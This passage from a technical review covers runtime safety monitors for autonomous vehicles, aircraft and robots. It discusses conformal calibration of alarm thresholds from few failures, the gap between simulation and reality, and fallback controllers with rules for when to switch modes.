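so it meets the target, although it misses one failure in five for someone who drives mostly in rain. Luo and colleagues name guarantees for specific conditions as a goal for future work. One solution is a separate threshold for each condition, but each needs its own calibration failures. Four conditions would take at least 76 failures for the average guarantee and 236 for a guarantee about each particular threshold at 95% confidence. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues face the same problem with aircraft, where engineers want an error estimate for each region of the surface but have little data for some regions.

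### Fifty unsafe flights

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* applies the method to flight tests, where real failures are too dangerous to collect. Test pilots perform abrupt manoeuvres to find out how a new aircraft responds, which nobody knows exactly beforehand. The study simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight counted as unsafe if its sideways acceleration reached 0.5 *g*, half the acceleration due to gravity.

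The researchers varied the aircraft's properties at random and simulated flights until they had 50 unsafe ones. Their monitor must raise an alarm at least 0.25 seconds before the aircraft reaches the limit, so that the pilot can abort. The monitor works in four steps.

1. It takes the last three readings of six quantities, including the roll rate, the rudder position and the sideways acceleration. The readings are 0.05 seconds apart.
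2. A linear model, fitted to the safe flights, uses these 18 numbers to forecast the six quantities 0.25 seconds ahead.
3. The monitor compares the forecast with the forecasts from recorded flights. The score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe case minus the squared distance to the nearest safe case, so a low score means danger.
4. It raises an alarm if the score is at or below the threshold.

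The same 50 failures serve as reference points for the score and as calibration failures for the threshold. This would make the threshold much too strict, because every failure is at distance zero from itself. The researchers avoid this by treating each failure as new and measuring its distance to the nearest of the other 49. For a 5% target, they set the threshold at the 49th of the 50 scores, counted from the most dangerous.

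Feldman and colleagues had proved that this reuse preserves the conformal guarantee for nearest-neighbour scores. It saves a substantial share of the data when failures are few. In an earlier experiment with 25 simulated drone crashes, they compared the method with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The random forest had to reserve 10 crashes for calibration, leaving 15 for training, and the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1 in 11, or 9.1%. The nearest-neighbour method used all 25 for both purposes and could guarantee a miss rate as low as 1 in 26, or 3.8%. At equal miss rates, a random forest that gave extra weight to the rare crashes raised about as many false alarms as the nearest-neighbour method, and the other standard classifiers raised more.

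The researchers built the flight-test monitor ten times, each time from a new set of 50 unsafe flights, and tested it on 500 flights. The average miss rate stayed below the target across the range of targets they tried. The monitor raised more false alarms when they left out the forecast or replaced it with principal component analysis.

A simpler score, which compared only the forecast sideways acceleration with the known limit, did better than the nearest-neighbour score. Its average miss rate was slightly above the target in places, which the researchers attribute to averaging over only ten repetitions. When engineers can write down the limit, as they could here, they may not need to learn it from examples. The nearest-neighbour score is meant for limits that are harder to specify, such as a pilot's judgement of what is unsafe.

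The experiment averaged the miss rate over ten monitors, so it supports the average guarantee but provides less evidence about any one monitor. The test flights came from the same simulator and range of aircraft properties as the calibration flights, so a real aircraft outside that range would need the corrections for changed conditions.

### Calibrating on whole runs

A monitor that checks for danger 20 times a second makes 1,200 checks a minute, and successive checks are far from independent. Engineers can still get a guarantee for the whole run if they take exactly one score from each failed run.

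Feldman and colleagues use one state from each failed run, the state in which the run first became unsafe. The flight-test monitor uses the state 0.25 seconds earlier, so an alarm that comes too late counts as a miss. Because these states come from separate runs, they are independent of one another, though states within a run are not. If the monitor catches at least 95% of these states at a given threshold, it also catches at least 95% of failed runs, because earlier checks in a run can only add chances of an alarm.

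This method is somewhat cautious, since many failed runs will have set off an alarm before the final state. Engineers can instead record the highest risk score that each failed run reaches by the deadline for a useful warning. If a run scores 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6 at the deadline, its highest score is 0.8, and any threshold up to 0.8 would have caught it in time. Ranking the highest scores instead of the final ones gives a threshold at least as high, and usually fewer false alarms, with the same 5% guarantee.

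Treating every moment as a separate calibration case would break the guarantee, just as counting repeated frames would distort a certification test. If 20 failed runs each provide 50 moments, engineers have 1,000 scores, and a 5% target would put the threshold at the 50th lowest. But those 50 lowest scores could all come from one run that the behaviour model failed to recognize.

Repeated checks help catch failures but cause more false alarms per run, as in the highway tests of Cheng and colleagues. Engineers therefore have to count the safe runs with at least one alarm, as Feldman and colleagues do.

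Engineers can also apply the conformal method to safe runs, by ranking the highest score from each run and setting the threshold near the top of that list. With 99 safe runs, a threshold just above the fifth-highest score limits the average false-alarm rate to 5% of runs. Safe runs are plentiful, so this takes little extra simulation. But this threshold may be higher than the one that limits misses to 5%. Then no threshold meets both targets, and the engineers need a better behaviour model or a fallback mode mild enough that more frequent false alarms are acceptable.

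## When the world differs from the simulator

Conformal calibration works only if future failures resemble the calibration failures, which engineers usually collect in a simulator. No simulator matches the world exactly. Langford's street images, for example, have synthetic raindrops added to them. The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the world.

### Why more simulated runs do not help

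Suppose a monitor misses 5% of simulated failures and 9% of real ones. A test on 100 simulated failures gives an estimate of about 5%, with a 95% margin of roughly four points either way, so the range still includes the real rate of 9%. A test on 10,000 simulated failures narrows the margin to 0.4 points, which excludes 9%. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of failures tested, but the difference between the simulated and real rates stays at four points, so the larger test only makes engineers more confident in the wrong figure.

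The same problem affects the search for failures, because searching a simulator can't find a failure that never happens in it. *Testing in Sim and Real*, a short project summary, notes that the reality gap causes failures that extensive sampling alone cannot discover.

### How different gaps affect the threshold

**Changed frequencies.** A condition may be more common in use than in the simulator. The last section described a monitor that misses 21% of failures in rain and 1% of the others. It meets its 5% target only if at most a fifth of failures happen in rain. If half of them do, as in a wet winter, it misses 11% of all failures.

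Lindemann and colleagues describe a correction called weighted conformal prediction. It weights each calibration failure by how common its conditions are in use divided by how common they were in calibration. In this example, the weight is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 for failures in rain and 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 for the others. Engineers then set the threshold by share of total weight instead of by number of failures. Because the weights are unequal, 100 calibration failures give only about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. Engineers may be able to set the weights from weather records, without any real failures, but the simulator has to be right about what happens in rain.

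**Poor simulation.** A simulated water drop may only blur the street behind it, while a real one also bends the light. Real failures may therefore get different scores from simulated ones. If failure scores are normally distributed and the threshold misses 5% of failures in simulation, it will miss 13% of real failures when their scores are half a standard deviation lower, and 26% when they are a full standard deviation lower. Reweighting cannot fix this, because every simulated score is wrong in the same way. Engineers need real trials or a more cautious threshold.

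The threshold gives no assurance about conditions that nobody simulated, such as snow. If 10% of real failures occur in such conditions, and the monitor misses all of those and 5% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 14.5%.

### Adding a few real trials

In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) combine many runs of a rough simulator with a few trials on the real machine. They tested the method on a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and on a small racing car that follows a curved path. The arm's simulator ignored how far the arm can reach, and the car's simulator ignored sideways slip at high speed.

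The method works as follows.

1. They run the simulator on a grid of 900 contexts, first without disturbances and then at various noise levels. They set aside the contexts that fail without noise and those that fail at every noise level tried.
2. Among the remaining contexts, they look for those that exercise the system most, such as starting positions from which the block moves a long way. They divide these into clusters and run one real trial near the centre of each.
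3. They fit a Gaussian process to the real results and the simulated failures together.
4. They divide the contexts that the Gaussian process predicts to be safe into clusters. The next real trial uses the cluster centre farthest from all earlier trials. They refit the model and repeat until the budget runs out.

They then tested the predictions on 20 random real trials per system.

| | Robot arm | Racing car |
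|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the context | 2 (position of the block) | 2 (width of the path, speed) |
| Real trials in step 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Real trials in step 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Failures predicted, simulation only | 11% | 36% |
| Failures predicted, with real trials | 89% | 100% |
| Safe trials predicted, simulation only | 91% | 100% |
| Safe trials predicted, with real trials | 82% | 100% |

For the arm, these percentages come from nine failures and 11 safe trials. The simulator alone predicted one of the nine failures, and the combined method predicted eight. False alarms rose from one to two. With one miss in nine failures, the combined method's true miss rate could be as high as 43%, at 95% confidence. The car's perfect score is based on 11 or 14 failures, so its true miss rate could be around 20%.

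Parashar and colleagues compared the method only with a model that had no real data. The results therefore show that 20 or 30 real trials can correct a poor simulator, but not whether choosing those trials carefully works better than choosing them at random.

Both systems also failed in about half or more of the random trials, and only two numbers described each context. Twenty trials spread evenly over two numbers are about 22% of each range apart. The same spacing over the four numbers that describe a raindrop would take 400 trials.

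Real trials cover only contexts that the current model predicts to be safe. This helps find failures the model missed, but does little to correct a simulator that is too pessimistic. If the simulator wrongly predicts a failure, nobody tries that context on the real machine, so the false alarm may remain.

### Calibrating for a bounded shift

Robust conformal prediction accounts for the gap between simulation and reality without real trials. Engineers assume a limit on how much the scores of real and simulated failures can differ, and set the threshold for the worst case within that limit.

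One way to measure the difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A failure scoring below the threshold is one such event, so

miss rate in the world ≤ miss rate in simulation + total variation distance.

If the distance between the simulator and the world can add three percentage points to the miss rate, engineers who want a 5% miss rate in the world have to calibrate at 5% − 3% = 2% in simulation. They then need at least (1 − 0.02) ÷ 0.02 = 49 calibration failures, compared with 19 when there is no gap. For this distance, Lindemann and colleagues' general formula reduces to the same subtraction.

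| Assumed limit on the shift | Miss rate to calibrate at | Simulated failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19 |
| 1 point | 4% | 24 |
| 2 points | 3% | 33 |
| 3 points | 2% | 49 |
| 4 points | 1% | 99 |
| 4.5 points | 0.5% | 199 |
| 5 points or more | not possible | no number is enough |

The extra failures are fairly quick to simulate. At a failure rate of 1%, collecting 30 more takes about 3,000 runs, or six hours at the speed of Langford's simulated drives. The rise in false alarms is a bigger drawback. In the earlier example, where the average scores of failures and safe cases are three standard deviations apart, lowering the miss rate from 5% to 2% raises the false-alarm rate from 9% to 17%.

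#### How anyone knows the limit

Checking the three-point limit requires real failures. If engineers had 59 and the monitor caught them all, they could certify a miss rate of at most 5% without assuming anything about the shift. With only 19, they could calibrate on real failures instead of simulated ones. So a team that needs robust conformal prediction because it has almost no real failures cannot check the limit that the method assumes.

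Lin and colleagues tested the method in simulation on the small racing car described earlier and on a second car that shares a track with other vehicles. The target error rate was 10%. They assumed the largest shift that their amount of calibration data allowed, without using a measurement of the shift. This was eight points for the first car and three for the second.

Estimates of the actual distances exceeded the limits even for runs under familiar conditions, at 14 points for the first car and 16 for the second. Under changed conditions, they ranged from 17 to 45 points. All of these are above the 10% target, so no permissible limit would have been large enough. Estimates of this distance from small samples tend to be too high, which may partly explain the result on familiar runs.

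In their tests on familiar runs with the first car, the robust range contained the true margin 41% of the time and the ordinary conformal range 92%. In theory, the robust range should be wider and contain the true margin at least as often, so the poor results may come partly from how the researchers implemented the method.

### Adjusting the monitor while it runs

Lin and colleagues' own monitor needs no limit on the shift, because it learns from its recent errors. A neural network predicts the car's next five states from the last five, and the monitor calculates the margin to a collision. It subtracts an allowance for prediction error and raises an alarm if the result is below zero. Five steps later, the monitor can use the true margin to check whether the allowance was large enough.

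The allowance depends on an error level, which starts at 0.10 and changes after every check:

new level = old level + 0.005 × (0.10 − *e*),

where *e* is 1 if the allowance was too small and 0 if it was large enough. An error lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next allowance larger. A correct result raises it by 0.0005. Nine correct results thus cancel one error, so the long-run error rate approaches 10% whatever the conditions. This method is called adaptive conformal prediction.

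The adjustment is slow. Starting from 0.10, the level takes 23 errors in a row to reach zero. With these settings, the share of errors over *T* steps is in theory at most 0.10 + 21 ÷ *T*. This limit is 20.5% for a run of 200 steps, the longest in the first study, and falls to 11% at 2,100 steps.

The guarantee also applies to the error rate over all moments of driving, most of which are safe. If a car is in danger 5% of the time, the monitor could be wrong at every dangerous moment and still keep its error rate below 10%. Adaptive conformal prediction therefore does not limit the miss rate.

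To correct the predictions themselves, Lin and colleagues save the stretches of driving where the error was large, group them and train an additional network on each group. The monitor then uses whichever network best matches the current driving. They keep the original network available because a retrained one can get worse at situations the original handled well. In one example, the retrained network improved at corners but got worse on straights.

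The first car steers using 21 laser distance readings. Lin and colleagues recorded 407 runs under normal conditions and 200 under each changed condition, such as missing or noisy readings. The second car trained with one other vehicle on the track and then encountered up to five. The table gives the average miss rate, followed by the share of alarms that were correct.

| Method | Five readings missing | Strongest noise | Up to five other vehicles |
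|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without allowance | 52% / 100% | 21% / 97% | 18% / 71% |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 44% / 85% | 10% / 79% | 10% / 67% |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | 44% / 92% | 4% / 61% | 3% / 54% |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 6% / 76% | 2% / 79% | 2% / 59% |

When five readings were missing, the adaptive allowance missed as many violations as the ordinary one, and only retraining made a large difference. But the extra networks were trained on recordings from the changed condition, so the last row describes a monitor already trained on that condition. A car that loses five readings for the first time would get the results in the row above.

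The monitor also had error-free positions for the car and every obstacle. A camera system with a raindrop on the lens does not, and if it fails to detect a pedestrian, it may calculate a comfortable margin both before and after the event.

### Markov models with ranges of probabilities

A monitor can also be more cautious where it has little data. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) build such a monitor with hidden Markov models. These models list the states a system can be in and the probabilities of moving between them. The monitor receives only noisy observations of the state. In one example, an aircraft comes in to land while vehicles cross the runway, and its sensors give only the vehicles' approximate positions.

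Skurka and colleagues replace each transition probability with a range, which starts close to 0–100% and narrows as simulated runs pass through the state. Suppose the starting range runs from 1% to 99% and counts as ten observations. If a vehicle then enters the runway on nine of 90 occasions, the update gives

lower end = (10 × 0.01 + 9) ÷ (10 + 90) = 9.1%,

upper end = (10 × 0.99 + 9) ÷ (10 + 90) = 18.9%.

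After 99 entries on 990 occasions, the range would be 9.9% to 10.9%. When new data contradict the current range, the method gives the old data less weight, so the range adapts faster.

The monitor calculates the highest risk of a violation within a set number of steps that the probability ranges allow. States that few runs have visited still have wide ranges, so they tend to get high risk estimates. An ordinary model, with a single estimate for each probability, can be badly wrong about rare states without any sign of it.

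Skurka and colleagues tested this on known Markov models, so they could calculate the ideal risk estimate and compare against it. In a problem with two robots and 1,001 states, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, usually slightly. The version with ranges almost always overestimated it. In an artificial problem with states that runs rarely reach, the ordinary model estimated a low risk for some high-risk sequences.

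The method also chooses where to simulate next. It calculates the highest and lowest possible risk for each test sequence and starts new runs from states where the two are far apart. In a variant of a larger robot problem, choosing states this way matched the accuracy of undirected sampling after exploring about two-thirds as many states, but it made little difference in one of the landing problems.

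On the two largest landing problems, with 10,760 and 21,520 states, no method came close to the ideal estimates, and the full version of the larger one did not finish within 12 hours. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped learning too early and that violations were much rarer in these problems than in the smaller ones, as they would be in a system safe enough to use on the road.

These ranges cover the uncertainty from having few simulated runs, and they shrink as runs accumulate even if the simulator is wrong. The monitor is guaranteed to be cautious only if the true probabilities lie within the ranges and the list of states is complete. When Skurka and colleagues hid some variables in a snakes-and-ladders game from the learner, the monitor underestimated the risk for some sequences. Engineers could widen the ranges to allow for the reality gap, for example from 9–19% to 5–25%,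 but they would again have to guess by how much.

### Checking predictions later and retraining

A monitor has to predict within a fraction of a second, but engineers can check its predictions afterwards with slower, more accurate methods. *Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) builds these checks into a loop and tests it on a simulated hospital robot that escorts patients and carries equipment for a doctor. A fast model predicts the probability that the mission will succeed from quantities such as battery charge, walking speed and the patient's health. If that probability is 0.9 or lower, a planner looks for better settings, such as a different robot speed. The checking loop then runs in the background.

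1. Verify: a slower reference model estimates the probability of success under the new settings. If the fast model predicted success above 0.9 and the reference model disagrees, the loop has found an error.
2. Augment: the program generates 50 new cases close to the one that went wrong.
3. Improve: the reference model labels the new cases, and the program retrains the fast model on the old and new data together.

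Each repair adds 50 training cases, a tenth of the 500 that the fast model started with. If the reference model simulated each case 100 times to estimate its probability of success, those 50 cases would take 5,000 runs.

Benecchi and colleagues tried three ways of generating the new cases. The first and simplest draws them at random from near the error. The second imitates combinations of values that often occur together in the existing data. The third estimates which quantities most influenced the wrong prediction and varies those more widely. With a detailed simulation as the reference, the loop reduced the average prediction error by 16%, 17% and 21% respectively. The advantage of the third method was statistically significant but small. With a less detailed reference model, the reductions were between 8% and 9%, and the differences between the methods could have been due to chance.

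The loop checks only the settings that the planner chose. If the fast model wrongly predicts that the original settings will fail, the robot changes them unnecessarily and the loop does not detect the mistake. The loop therefore corrects missed failures more than false alarms.

The reference model is a simulator, so it can differ from the real system, and Benecchi and colleagues say they do not address those differences. The loop brings the fast model closer to the simulator even where the simulator is wrong. Benecchi and colleagues suggest continually updating the reference model with observations from the real system. To close the gap between the simulator and the real system, the check has to use real outcomes.

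To check a monitor for a camera with a raindrop on the lens, engineers could have people label the road users in a sample of recorded images and compare the labels with the detector's output. Where the monitor missed a failure, they could simulate more drops of similar size and position, or collect more real images like the one it missed. Collision predictions are harder to check because the car brakes after an alarm, so nobody learns whether it would have crashed.

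Retraining changes the scores, so the old alarm threshold no longer applies. Engineers can set a new one by running the retrained model on the same calibration failures. But if conditions have changed, they need at least 19 new failures for a 5% target. The errors that the loop found are not a random sample.

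## Switching to a safer mode

An alarm prevents a failure only if the system then operates more safely. Engineers therefore have to decide which fallback mode to use, how high the risk must be before the system enters it, and when the system may leave it.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

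- an advanced controller, which performs well but is too complex to verify, and which normally runs the system;
- a baseline controller, which is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system within safe limits;
- a decision module, also verified, which hands control to the baseline controller before the advanced one can cause an accident.

The Boeing 777's flight control software similarly pairs a sophisticated new controller with a second one based on the older 747.

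The decision module only has to check that the baseline controller could still recover after the advanced controller's command, not whether the command is a good one. Suppose the baseline controller of a car simply brakes, as in the earlier example of warning time. From 50 km/h the car needs 23 m to stop, including the delay before the brakes act, and with ten checks a second it travels another 1.4 m between checks. The module must therefore switch when a stationary obstacle is a little over 24 m away, regardless of the advanced controller's command.

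This calculation requires the distance to the obstacle. If a raindrop hides a pedestrian and no other sensor detects the person, the module has no distance to use, and the advanced controller keeps running. A behaviour model can raise an alarm here because it predicts that detection will fail. But the decision to switch then depends on an unverified neural network, so the proof behind Simplex no longer covers the whole system.

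Proving a baseline controller safe can also be difficult. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes the need for this proof ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software). The baseline controller proposes a sequence of commands, such as braking to a stop. The decision module checks whether the system would stay safe if it carried out the advanced controller's next command and then this sequence. If so, the module allows the command and stores the sequence. Otherwise, it uses the last sequence it stored, which has already passed the check. With this design, even controllers that sometimes give unsafe commands can provably avoid collisions between F-16 aircraft. The proof still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

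### MoDALAS and the rover

MoDALAS, a framework by Langford and colleagues for managing learned systems in use, connects a behaviour model to a fallback through a goal model, which is a tree of requirements. The top of the tree is a broad goal, such as navigating safely, and the bottom consists of checks on individual values, such as whether the speed is within its limit. The behaviour model's predicted category is one of the values checked, so the software can respond to an unreliable object detector the same way it responds to low tyre pressure.

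The software runs a loop of four steps:

1. Monitor: it collects sensor readings and the behaviour model's latest prediction.
2. Analyse: it evaluates the goal model and, if a requirement is violated, selects a response from a prepared list.
3. Plan: it translates that response into settings for the particular vehicle.
4. Execute: it applies the settings once the vehicle is in a state where the change is safe.

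Langford and colleagues demonstrated the loop on a 1:5-scale rover at a construction site. They trained its behaviour model on simulated rain, dust clouds and lens flares. The categories differ slightly from those in the street experiments. A recall loss below 5% has "little impact", a loss of 5% to 10% means the detector is "degraded", and a larger loss means it is "compromised". In normal mode, the rover's speed limit is 0.3 or 0.4 and its minimum distance from objects is 0.5 or 0.8, depending on whether a pedestrian is present. The units are presumably metres per second and metres.

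In the main scenario, the rover approaches a construction worker as a dump truck drives off.

1. **Input.** The truck raises a dust cloud, which obscures the camera images.
2. **Predicted category.** The behaviour model's output changes from "little impact" to "degraded".
3. **Goal violated.** For a degraded detector, the goal model requires a distance of at least 1.0 and a speed of at most 0.2. The rover's current settings don't meet this requirement.
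4. **Action.** The software selects the response "Reconfigure to Cautious Mode" and changes two settings in the route planner, the minimum distance and the maximum speed. The rover slows down and passes objects at a greater distance.
5. **Return.** When the dust settles, the prediction goes back to "little impact" and the software restores the old settings.

In another scenario, sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the cameras. The behaviour model predicts "compromised". The goal model requires a speed of zero for that prediction, so the rover stops until the flare disappears.

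Langford and colleagues built the loop into the rover's software, but they call the result a proof of concept and present these scenarios as illustrations. They don't report the number of drives, the reaction times, or the number of collisions with and without the loop. They measured how simulated dust clouds affect the detector's recall. For real weather, they give two Waymo images with raindrops on the lens. The behaviour model predicted possible misdetections in both, but two images are far too few to estimate a miss rate.

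### When the risk justifies a switch

Switching makes sense when its expected cost is lower than that of carrying on. Let L be the cost of a failure and C the cost of switching, for example through delay. Let p be the chance of failure over the next stretch of driving in normal mode, and q the chance in fallback mode. The expected costs are

normal mode: p × L,

fallback mode: q × L + C.

Fallback is cheaper when p × L > q × L + C. Dividing by L gives the switching rule:

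switch when p > q + C/L.

Suppose q is 0.5% and C/L is 2%, so one failure is as bad as 50 switches. The system should switch when p exceeds 2.5%. At p = 5%, the expected loss is 5% of L in normal mode and 2.5% of L in fallback mode, so switching halves it. At p = 1%, switching would raise it from 1% to 2.5% of L.

If the behaviour model overstates p, the system switches too often. A model trained on equal numbers of failures and safe cases overstates p when failures are rarer in use, unless engineers correct its output for the failure rate. If failures make up 2% of cases in use, an output of 0.10 means a true chance of failure of 0.23%. The system should switch when the true chance exceeds 2.5%, which corresponds to an uncorrected output of 0.56. If the uncorrected output were compared with 2.5% instead, the system would switch at 0.10, with an expected loss about 11 times that of carrying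 on.

Overstatement can also come from how a monitor defines risk. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, considers an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Engineers prove beforehand that the vehicle is safe under certain assumptions, for example that its distance estimates are accurate to within a set limit. The proposed monitor estimates the probability that these assumptions still hold. But a violated assumption doesn't always lead to a failure, so 95% confidence in the assumptions only means that the chance of failure is at most 5%. An engineer who uses 5% as p would switch, even if the true chance is below 2.5%. Ruchkin and colleagues want to narrow this gap by ignoring assumptions that don't matter at the moment. For example, once the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the possibility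 of overlooking it no longer matters.

For severe failures, q matters more than C/L. If a failure does as much harm as 10,000 switches, C/L is only 0.01% and the threshold is 0.51%, almost all of it from q. If the true value of q is 1.5%, the threshold should be about three times as high. Engineers therefore need evidence about the fallback mode as well. By the zero-miss rule, they need 598 fallback runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that q is at most 0.5%. Those runs must take place in the conditions that trigger alarms, because a fallback that works in clear weather may not work when the lens is wet.

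The switching rule can also conflict with a conformal threshold, which limits the miss rate but doesn't account for the consequences of switching. To catch 95% of failures, a monitor may have to raise alarms in cases where the true chance of failure is 0.3%. If q is 0.5%, switching in those cases makes a failure more likely. Engineers can check for this by measuring, in a random sample from the conditions of use, how often the system fails when the score is just above the threshold. If those failures are too rare to justify switching, they need a fallback that is safer or has fewer other drawbacks, a better behaviour model, or a higher threshold, which will miss more failures.

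### Late alarms, unsafe fallbacks and ignored warnings

A correct alarm is useless if the fallback has too little time to work. The car in the earlier example needs 1.7 seconds' warning to avoid a stationary obstacle, so an alarm two seconds ahead leaves the software only 0.3 seconds to spare. It may need longer if it has to wait for a safe moment to switch, as MoDALAS does to avoid halting the rover during a fast turn. A later framework in Langford's dissertation can respond by requesting manual control and emailing the user. This could suit a small rover that is safe to leave standing, but a driver alerted by email could not take over a moving car in time.

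The fallback may also be dangerous in the current context. Stopping is usually safe in a car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway. If stopping on the motorway has a 4% chance of causing a collision, the threshold in the example rises from 2.5% to 6%. If p is 5%, the car should carry on or look for another way to reduce the risk. A single value of q for all conditions would miss this difference.

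Some fallbacks also depend on the part that has failed. A rover in cautious mode can keep a greater distance only from objects it detects, so if dust hides a worker from the camera, the mode doesn't help unless another sensor, such as lidar, detects the worker. Physical damage causes similar problems. For example, a baseline controller verified for working brakes may not be safe with worn ones. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* deals with faults in actuators, the parts that carry out a system's commands, such as motors and brakes.

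When a person has to respond, the frequency of false alarms matters too. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 600 checks a minute, so a 1% false-alarm rate per check produces about six false alarms a minute. An operator is likely to stop taking the alarms seriously or turn the monitor off. If the monitor misses 5% of failures and the operator responds to only 60% of the correct alarms, then 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of failures get a response, and the effective miss rate is 43%.

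Limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a rate of at most 1 in 36,000 checks, or about 0.003%. Testing this requires no examples of failures and relatively little driving. If false alarms occur independently, three hours of safe driving without a false alarm supports a rate below one an hour at 95% confidence.

### Preventing rapid switching

An automatic system that switches at every alarm may keep going back and forth between modes. Repeated braking and accelerating can itself be a hazard, especially with other traffic behind. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) addresses this problem in a design for an uncrewed aircraft that follows a runway's centreline by camera. The switch must not bounce between fallbacks or cause sudden jolts that could damage the aircraft. It can phase out the old controller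 gradually, and formal rules checked during operation determine when it may switch.

A common remedy for bouncing is hysteresis, which means using a higher threshold for entering fallback mode than for leaving it. The switching rule provides a way to choose the two thresholds. Let S be the cost of each change of mode in either direction, in addition to the cost C of driving the next stretch in fallback. Entering fallback is worthwhile when

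p > q + (C + S)/L,

and returning to normal is worthwhile when

p < q + (C − S)/L.

With q at 0.5%, C/L at 2% and S/L at 0.5%, the system enters fallback when its estimate of p rises above 3% and returns to normal mode when the estimate falls below 2%. If five successive estimates are 2.4%, 2.6%, 2.4%, 2.7% and 2.3%, a system that starts in normal mode and has a single threshold of 2.5% would switch four times. With thresholds of 3% and 2%, it would stay in normal mode.

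Engineers can also require several alarms in a row before the system switches. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per check would produce three in a row only about once in 28 hours. But successive images are very similar, so one false alarm is likely to be followed by others, and the real benefit is smaller. Waiting for the third alarm also delays the switch by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m.

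Requiring three successive high scores before switching changes which failures the monitor catches, so engineers have to calibrate this requirement together with the threshold. For each failed run, they can take the lowest score in every group of three successive checks before the deadline and record the highest of these values. If a run's scores are 0.3, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the lowest scores in the three groups are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, so the recorded value is 0.6. Ranking the recorded values in the usual way gives a conformal guarantee for the whole procedure, and a 5% target again needs at least 19 failures.

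A sensor reading that is only slightly off can also trigger a needless response. In a third rover scenario, the friction sensor reads 1.9 when the goal model requires 2, and the tyre pressure is also slightly off. With strict requirements, the software would respond to a possible brake failure, for example by notifying a supervisor. Langford and colleagues instead allow requirements to be partly satisfied. The friction score falls from 1 at a reading of 2 to 0 at 1.5, and any score above 0.5 is acceptable. The reading of 1.9 scores about 0.8, so the rover continues. The drawback is that the software doesn't respond to a real loss of friction until the reading falls to 1.75.

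#### Returning to normal mode

The rover returns to its normal settings when the predicted category goes back to "little impact". Langford and colleagues describe no waiting period, so one wrong prediction could end the fallback too early. Suppose a behaviour model mistakes a harmful raindrop for a harmless one in 20% of images. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in a second, at ten checks per second, would be 89%.

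Requiring ten harmless predictions in a row would almost eliminate independent mistakes. But the model may make the same wrong prediction for every image with a particular drop. In that case, a physical change, such as the wiper clearing the lens, is better evidence than more harmless predictions.

A long wait can also keep the system in fallback unnecessarily. If the system stays there for five seconds after every alarm, and 1% of checks raise independent false alarms, it spends about 40% of safe driving time in fallback. A system that has stopped may stay stopped indefinitely if the cause, such as dirt on the lens, doesn't go away by itself. The design then needs another way to leave fallback, such as cleaning the camera or asking a person to inspect it.

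### Choosing among several responses

A car can often reduce its risk without stopping. When several responses are possible, the system chooses the one with the lowest total expected loss. The table gives an invented example, with losses as percentages of L. Slowing down incurs a loss of 0.5% and stopping incurs 2%. Each figure in the table is the sum of this loss and the chance of failure under that response.

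| Condition | Drive normally | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lens | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |
| Small raindrop | 2.0 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |
| Large raindrop | 10.0 | 4.0 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |

The car should drive normally with a clear lens, slow down for the small drop and stop for the large one. If stopping were the only fallback, the car would have to drive normally with the small drop, which has a higher expected loss. Graded responses also make false alarms less harmful, since an unnecessary slowdown is a quarter as bad as an unnecessary stop. But they require more data, because engineers need to know the chance of failure for every response in every condition. A behaviour model trained only on runs in normal mode cannot predict how often a slower car will fail.

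*Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, slides from a programme funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes how later work extended Simplex from one backup controller to several recovery actions. He and Schumann try a second neural network before resorting to a verified fallback. Their two networks do the same job but have different weaknesses. One has a small bias when the aircraft is on one side of the centreline, and the other is more accurate there but has large errors far out on the opposite side. If simulations show that the inactive network performs well in the current conditions, the system switches to it with little loss of performance. Each simulation takes about three minutes because the aircraft taxis down the whole runway in real time, so 1,000 runs would take about 50 hours one at a time.

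The best response also depends on the cause of the problem. In the example used for *ROSA*, a framework for adaptive robots, an underwater vehicle activates a function to recover a failed thruster, and changes its search altitude if visibility changes while it is searching for a pipeline. A single failure score cannot distinguish between these two causes. Ruchkin and colleagues list this as an open problem for their monitor, which would have to identify why confidence has fallen before the vehicle could respond appropriately.

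Camilli, Mirandola and Scandurra (2023), in *Enforcing Resilience in Cyber-physical Systems via Equilibrium Verification at Runtime*, go further and take the effects of a response on later decisions into account. One of their examples is a search-and-rescue robot that must keep a protective distance from people in more than 95% of runs. Their model gives every possible action a value:

value of an action = sum over next states of [probability × (reward + γ × value of that state)].

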